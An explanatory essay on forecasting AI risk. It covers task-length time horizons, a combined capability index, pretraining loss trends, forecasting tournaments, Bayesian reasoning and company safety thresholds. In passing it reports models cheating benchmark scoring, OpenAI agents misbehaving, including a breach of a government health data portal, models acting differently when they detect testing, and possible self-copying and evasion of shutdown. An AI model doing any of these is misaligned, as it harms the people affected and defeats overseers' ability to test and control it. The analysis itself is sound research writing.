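The outcome will be known by 2029, but it will be only weak evidence about whose method is better or how well the two would forecast anything else. If the explosion happens, the 50% forecast will have given it 2.5 times the probability that Erdil's 20% forecast did. If it doesn't, Erdil's forecast will have given that result 1.6 times the probability that the other did.

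## How well do capability and deployment indicators work as forecasts?

Researchers can check a forecast of next year's AI test scores next year, but they must wait until close to 2030 to check a forecast of superintelligence by then. Developers and outside groups test most major AI models soon after release. These capability indicators go back several years, and forecasters extend them by fitting a line to past results. Deployment indicators, such as incident reports, cover fewer years and have more gaps.

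### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known capability indicator comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model is often several times faster.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. METR then runs each model six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which has roughly this form:

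ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are numbers estimated from the model's results. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power a/b. With invented values of 4.2 for a and 0.6 for b, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, and the horizon drops to 26 minutes. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can therefore still be unreliable on half-hour tasks.

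A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The experts had no background on the tasks, so their times are comparable to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

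In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A test can't measure the horizon of a model that passes nearly all its tasks, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

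### One scale for many tests

The research group Epoch AI finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top. It tries to get around this problem by combining many benchmarks into the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale on which researchers can compare models that never took the same tests.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

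expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from published scores, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very high nor very low. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

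Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Index value | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well near a score of 145 on Epoch AI's index but cannot separate them above about 165. The index will keep distinguishing the strongest models only as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests.

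The last two rows show the records set in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, up from the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would have reached about 168 by November 2026, so the new record came roughly five months early.

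The index and the time horizon imply similar rates of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, an index rising 14 points a year would imply a doubling about every 130 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, measured about 135 days for 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent, because both rely heavily on well-defined tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models for such tasks.

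### What a trend line assumes

A constant doubling time means that the horizon after n days is

horizon today × 2^(n / doubling time)

and small differences in the doubling time add up quickly. In late November 2025 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The end of 2026 was about 400 days away. Greenblatt's three doubling times give these forecasts:

| Period the trend comes from | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
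|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 210 days | 19 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 22 hours |
| 2025 | 135 days | 39 hours |

Cotra, whose earlier model estimated when developers could afford enough computation for transformative AI, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026 and now works at METR. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. That range is close to the spread in the table, so it mostly reflected uncertainty about which past trend would continue. By early March, with ten months to go, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours, and Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. Growing from five hours to 100 would require doubling about every 93 days, faster than any yearly rate in the record.

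Greenblatt had been wrong in the other direction a year earlier, when there seemed to be reasonably good arguments that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning would raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours, and horizons reached eight hours about six months later. The trend line would have been more accurate than the argument in 2025 and less accurate in 2026.

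The growth rate of time horizons is at least measured well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If people took twice as long as METR estimates on every task, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. A percentage error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

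Equal steps on the time-horizon scale do not always represent equal improvements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line fitted to the easier early growth could overpredict progress on longer tasks. In fact, growth has sped up at the lengths where each doubling is harder to achieve.

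Extrapolating the trend line also assumes that it will keep its shape. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It did not try to estimate a ceiling, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates. The fit therefore shows that no slowdown had begun by March 2025, but it can't rule out a later one.

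Cotra also questions whether very long tasks exist at all. Debugging one failing test is a one-hour job that can't be split among ten people, but a year-long software project usually consists of many shorter jobs. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, and a managing agent can divide a project into 80-hour pieces, they might make progress on projects of any size. The time horizon would then jump directly from 80 hours to no limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on long projects benefit from understanding the whole, but it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

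### When the trend breaks

A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The usual formula is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next)

where the sum runs over N pieces of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

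In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. Over the nine months after the break, a forecaster who extended the old line would have expected a fall of under 0.02, while the new line gives nearly 0.12.

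The break could be partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the shape. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the early slope, and so the ratio of seven, but not the steep fall in 2026.

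If the break is real, the forecast depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. In that case, the fast fall should end when the backlog runs out. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research, the fall should continue or steepen. Both explanations fit nine months of data, so whether to extend the new line depends on which one the forecaster accepts. gw treats the backlog explanation as the default that others should have to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true.

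Loss also tracks only part of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. A forecaster who watched only loss between 2023 and 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI had almost stopped improving. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

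In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when the Epoch index and METR's own capability index did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Anyone forecasting AI progress in 2027 therefore has one indicator that has sped up sevenfold and two that have continued much as before.

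The Epoch index also had a break in 2024, when its slope roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The index follows whichever model is best at the time, so one company can cause a break in the trend for the whole field. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread, the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models alone, and Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a metric built from the second version of WeirdML, perhaps because recent training has not focused on that test's setting, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no tools.

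The timing matters because there is a second account of Anthropic's speed-up. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the gain. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the same one-off boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, a year later. Nobody attributed that earlier speed-up to AI doing research, since coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's pace should settle at the new rate if nostalgebraist is right, but may keep increasing if METR is.

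Some tests have no earlier trend to extrapolate. ARC-AGI-3 places models in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

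Epoch AI's formula shows that a near-zero score gives a forecaster little information. At 14 index points a year, going from 1% to 70.3% takes about two years (26 points) if a test is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about five years (68 points) if it is as shallow as WeirdML. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took eight months, so either that test is far steeper than both, or models improved at this kind of puzzle much faster than they improved in general. A score of 1% in March was compatible with all of these possibilities, so the people who treated it as a sign of a lasting weakness had very little evidence.

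### How forecasters have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% medians for extinction by AI, also included questions that would be settled sooner. In 2025, the institute reviewed how accurate the 2022 forecasts on these questions had been. The table shows how much probability each group had given to the results that AI systems reached by mid-2025.

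| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four errors are not independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have made all of them.

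The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions resolved by then. Both had been too optimistic about some climate technologies, for example. The review also found no relationship between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their views of long-term risks such as extinction.

The track record does not settle the disagreement between the 3% and 0.38% estimates. This is not very surprising, because nearly all of the scored AI questions were about what models could do, while Carlsmith's argument depends just as much on how hard the models are to align and how people respond to failures. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is a reason to trust them more about the speed of progress, but a much weaker reason to trust them about loss of control.

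The institute has since set up a standing panel of several hundred experts who regularly answer new questions, so that it can score forecasts more often. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. The institute also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to what happened. That forecast can eventually be scored, but only against expert opinion of AI progress, not the progress itself.

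### From test scores to effects

A forecast of a test score is useful for judging risk only if the score is informative about the world outside the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

Some of the gap comes from how tests score the work. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix faults in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes automatic checks. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. METR's November 2026 update therefore included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models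 had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, so it has helped most with coding and mathematics.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between test scores and real-world ability is not constant, which would mean that forecasters can't simply adjust for it. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of task that their models complete inside the companies. Naam compared these with time horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's measurements using the Epoch index. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation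 did.

Both sides of this comparison have weaknesses. The long horizons are extrapolations, because METR's tasks can't measure them directly. The companies' figures depend on which jobs their staff give to the models, and people may give better models harder and vaguer jobs, which would hold the figures down even as the models improve. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take nearly two years at the 2025 pace. A forecaster who used the benchmark trend to date the automation of research could be wrong by about that much from this choice alone.

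*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR tried to measure the effect more directly. It assigned people at random to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, the difference comes from the model and not from who chose to use it. But the pilot covers only one task, of a kind that models are good at, and it compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

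A chatbot's effect on opinion can depend heavily on how people encounter it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks with another chatbot, which covertly argued against the user's view whenever the subject came up, moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 point. A forecast of the covert chatbot's effect based on the open chatbot's would have been too high by a factor of about 20.

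The 21-point figure is a capability indicator because it measures what a chatbot can do when someone sits down to hear its case. The 1-point figure is closer to a deployment indicator, although it also comes from an experiment. That experiment covered one type of issue and one way of hiding the persuasion, so a different campaign might do better. The larger figure can still be right, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how often people will sit down to hear a chatbot's case.

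### Usage data and incident reports

Developers hold detailed records of how people use their models, but usage figures can rise much more than what people achieve with the models. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers a little more than twice as productive. Code is only one part of research, and when it takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

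Outsiders often can't check such figures. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, but readers who want to extend the trend don't have the data points. METR also cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

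Incident reports, like conflict data coded from news, reflect both how much went wrong and how much somebody disclosed. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), and most dated from May or June. The agents may have behaved better in the summer, or the later cases may not have come out yet.

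Delays in disclosure can make incident counts misleading. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government was not told until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). An analyst who counted public incidents in July would have missed a break-in to a government health system. Suppose ten incidents happen every month and each takes three months to become public. The counts for the latest three months will then be zero, which will look like a sudden improvement. Epidemiologists correct for late case reports by estimating how long they usually take, but this works only if the delay is fairly stable, and a company can change its disclosure policy at any time.

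A count of incidents also needs a denominator. Nineteen cases would be alarming out of a thousand comparable tasks carried out by OpenAI's agents, but reassuring out of a billion. As with protest counts, the number may rise only because more people are using the systems or looking for failures. Incident reports are better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how fast it is becoming more common.

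Developers and evaluators test models for such failures before release. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, as METR found when it compared tests of alignment with tests of ability, so good behaviour in a test is a weaker predictor of good behaviour in use.

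## What carries over to AI, and how can arguments and indicators be combined?

The Task Force estimated its model from 117 onsets of instability. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because none has happened, so the broad arguments about AI risk are not structural models in the same sense. The Task Force's researchers used theory to choose which conditions to test, then used past cases to estimate which ones mattered and by how much. Carlsmith's argument names six claims that would have to be true, but their probabilities come from Carlsmith's judgement rather than past cases.

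These arguments are closer to untested theories of civil war, which have often performed poorly once tested. Fearon and Laitin developed their theory from close study of real wars, but models built on it forecast badly. An argument about AI may forecast better, but sounding plausible is little evidence of accuracy, since their theory sounded plausible too.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 26% in each of the past ten years, there would still have been a 5% chance of no catastrophe (0.74¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only very high yearly risks. They are even weaker evidence about the next ten years, because the AI systems of 2016 were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

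### How AI differs from states

A country's regime type and infant mortality usually change little in two years, so the Task Force could forecast two years ahead from data it already had. The length of task that AI models can finish doubled about every 135 days in 2025, and at that pace it would grow about 40-fold in two years. A two-year forecast about AI therefore concerns systems very unlike any that researchers have tested.

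The Task Force could also compare many countries, about 125 a year in its ranking exercise. A global AI catastrophe would happen once, to everyone, so there would be no unaffected cases to compare it with. Smaller harms are easier to study because forecasters can compare models, companies or uses of AI and count how often each goes wrong, if someone discloses the failures.

Disclosure is less reliable for AI than for countries. Outside organisations collected the data for the Task Force's four variables. Much of the data on AI comes from the companies whose systems are being assessed, and they have far more control over it than a government has over its infant mortality figure. They can withhold it, as Anthropic did with most of METR's best evidence, or train their models for the tests.

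It is also less clear what a probability of AI catastrophe refers to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the systems. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and has an interest in the view that careful companies make AI safer. But the point is fair, and it applies to countries too, since mediators and aid can change the risk of war. The record of onsets in countries, though, already includes the effects of ordinary diplomacy. AI has no such record, so forecasters must state which choices they assume.

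### Lessons that still apply

Relationships that hold in one period can fail in the next, as those in the Task Force's model did after 2004. In AI, pretraining loss became a poorer guide to a model's abilities once reinforcement learning also contributed to them. Such changes will probably come more often in AI than in politics because developers revise their training methods quickly.

For the same reason, one good year is not enough to show that a forecasting method works. Anyone who judged the task-length trend line only by 2025, when it did well, would have trusted it too much in 2026.

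In the studies of Colombia and Indonesia, models could predict where violence would happen but not when, and this distinction also matters for AI. For example, Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the danger of sabotage by AI systems will be greatest inside major AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained and tested. A regulator could use this expectation to decide where to look, but not to predict when sabotage might happen.

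### Should forecasters rely on arguments or on indicators?

The case for using arguments is that indicators measure only existing systems, while the danger Carlsmith describes comes from more capable ones. If a system behaves well until it can resist correction, the indicators will look reassuring until it is too late to act. The Task Force's model had a similar weakness in 2011, because coders could not record factionalism in a fully repressive state until the crisis had begun.

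Sceptics distrust arguments of this kind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an exercise in which a participant who was worried about AI summarised the sceptics' case. The participant said that sceptics see these arguments as taking many steps without direct evidence, relying on vague concepts such as "intelligence", and belonging to a type that is often wrong. But another worried participant pointed out that avoiding extinction also requires many things to go right. Counting steps therefore can't settle the matter, because either outcome can be described as needing many steps. A better test is whether any observation would lead the person making the argument to lower their estimate.

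One advantage of indicators is that forecasters can check them within months. Current information may also be especially useful for forecasting events without precedent, such as an AI catastrophe, since in Mueller and Rauh's tests news helped most in forecasting first outbreaks of violence.

However, Mueller and Rauh's model learned which topics come before violence from earlier outbreaks. There are no earlier AI catastrophes to learn from, so people have to decide which measurements count as warnings. Choosing badly can produce implausible results, such as the fairly high risk of civil war that Chiba and Gleditsch's events-only model gave Australia. Skill with short-term indicators also doesn't necessarily carry over to long-term risk, since forecasters' near-term accuracy in the persuasion tournament was unrelated to their views on extinction.

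### Combining them with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. If a "bad future" is one in which AI causes a catastrophe and a "good future" is one in which it doesn't, the rule is

new odds of a bad future = old odds × (share of bad futures with the sign ÷ share of good futures with the sign)

Suppose a broad argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1:9. Researchers then look for a warning sign that would appear in 80% of bad futures and 20% of good ones. If they find it, the odds quadruple to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%. The table compares this sign with one that is just as common in bad futures but much more common in good ones. All the figures are invented.

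| | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in bad futures | 80% | 80% |
| Appears in good futures | 20% | 60% |
| Ratio | 4 | 1.3 |
| Risk if the sign appears | 31% | 13% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 2.7% | 5.3% |

The two signs differ only in how often they appear when nothing goes wrong, so someone who noticed only that both usually come before a catastrophe would treat them as equally alarming. Rising test scores are probably more like sign B, since AI would become more capable in most good futures too.

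The Task Force's flag had a ratio of about 4.5 in its best decade, similar to sign A's. The researchers calculated that ratio by counting how often the flag appeared before onsets and in stable countries. But nobody can count signs across possible AI futures, so for AI the two percentages have to come from an argument about how catastrophes would happen. The argument therefore supplies both the starting probability and the judgement of which signs matter.

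How much a passed safety test should lower an estimate of AI risk depends on a theory of how models behave when they know they are being watched. Suppose the risk is 10% before the test, and that dangerous models would pass in 20% of bad futures and safe models in 90% of good ones. A pass would then cut the risk to 2.4%. If dangerous models could recognise the test and behave well during it, they might pass in 85% of bad futures, and a pass would cut the risk only to 9.5%. Researchers can partly check such a theory by experiment.

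Forecasters who apply the same rule can overcount evidence. If two independent signs each have a ratio of 4, together they raise the risk from 10% to 64%. But if the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds nothing, and the risk should stay at the 31% implied by the first sign alone. AI indicators often move together because they depend on the same developers, training methods and types of task. Ten benchmarks that all rise in the same month may be little more than one piece of evidence.

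Bayes' rule also shows why people can see the same evidence and still disagree. Sign A would raise a 20% estimate to 50%, but it would raise a 0.12% estimate only to about 0.5%. Four independent signs of that strength would raise the lower estimate to about 24% and the higher one to above 98%.

### What would change people's minds?

The estimates of 20% and 0.12% are real and come from the exercise described by Rosenberg and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the institute's earlier, larger tournament had not materially changed the views of either specialists or superforecasters.

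This time the institute chose 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk from AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, recommended many of them.

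Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The group and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions, and about an hour on each of four more.

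The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse to fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year that lasted at least a million years. The discussions did not cause all of this small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, after GPT-4 came out.

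Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. The median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%. They differed mainly over timing. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

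The table shows some of the questions about events by 2030. Each "risk" column gives the median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if the event happens. The starting medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
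| Experts accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
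| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes sense if those people are likely to learn something new, but the question doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade them. The concerned group's other leading questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics looked for evidence of deadly technology or an AI that actually sought power.

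The evaluator question was the best one for bringing the two sides together. It asks whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do all three things. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten but leave the concerned group's median at 25%, partly because some participants would take it as a sign that evaluations were working. A negative finding would lower the concerned group's median to about 23%.

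Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expect this question to close only about 5% of the gap. For a typical pair, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, mainly because a negative result would reassure the concerned participant. The question's wording may also make it hard to resolve. A model that opened several cloud accounts and restarted itself when one closed might count as evading shutdown, and so might one that broke into a secure data centre, which is far harder.

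The sceptics' low starting point limits how much they can expect any question to move them. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will rise to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The 2030 deadline matters too, because the catastrophe could still happen in the 70 years after it.

Several popular indicators did not work as cruxes. Neither group's median estimate would change if the US economy grew by 4% a year, if the government required testing before release, or if researchers published four demonstrations of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. They would be weak evidence because they would appear in good futures almost as often as in bad ones.

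The forecasts also imply how strong the useful signs were. Rosenberg and colleagues give examples that are as valuable as a typical participant's best question. The sceptic's example corresponds to an event about 3.5 times as common in bad futures as in good ones, and the concerned participant's to a reassuring event about five times as common in good futures as in bad ones. Sign A, with its ratio of 4, is about as strong as the best signs these people could find in eight weeks.

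The project was small, and the organisers chose people who disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts in general. Many of the forecasts took ten minutes, and most differences between neighbouring questions could be due to chance. The project does show that people can write down in advance what would change their minds, and that their theories affect how they would interpret the answer.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

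Companies already combine arguments and indicators in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's capabilities to precautions. Theory picks out the capabilities that would be dangerous, and tests and expert judgement decide whether a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
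- AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones, which could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.
- AI with enough access and independence that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. Each threshold depends on a theory of how harm would happen. The second threshold rests on the assumption that a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to new weapons. If the main obstacle were materials or laboratory equipment, a model could cross that threshold without much increase in danger.

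The fourth threshold has the most explicit measure. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a doubled rate would bring 81-fold. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

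Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November, which bases the decision on the overall rate of progress and "on what we expect from future models", and explicitly not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company's safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. A decision that the threshold has been met is therefore partly a forecast, and its accuracy depends on the same uncertain trends as other forecasts of AI progress.

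This approach allows a warning before the dangerous model exists, which is useful when systems change within months, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had passed the research threshold then in force, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its current policy, the company acknowledges that it can't specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders can't calculate the threshold's recall or precision because the measure isn't fixed before the results arrive.

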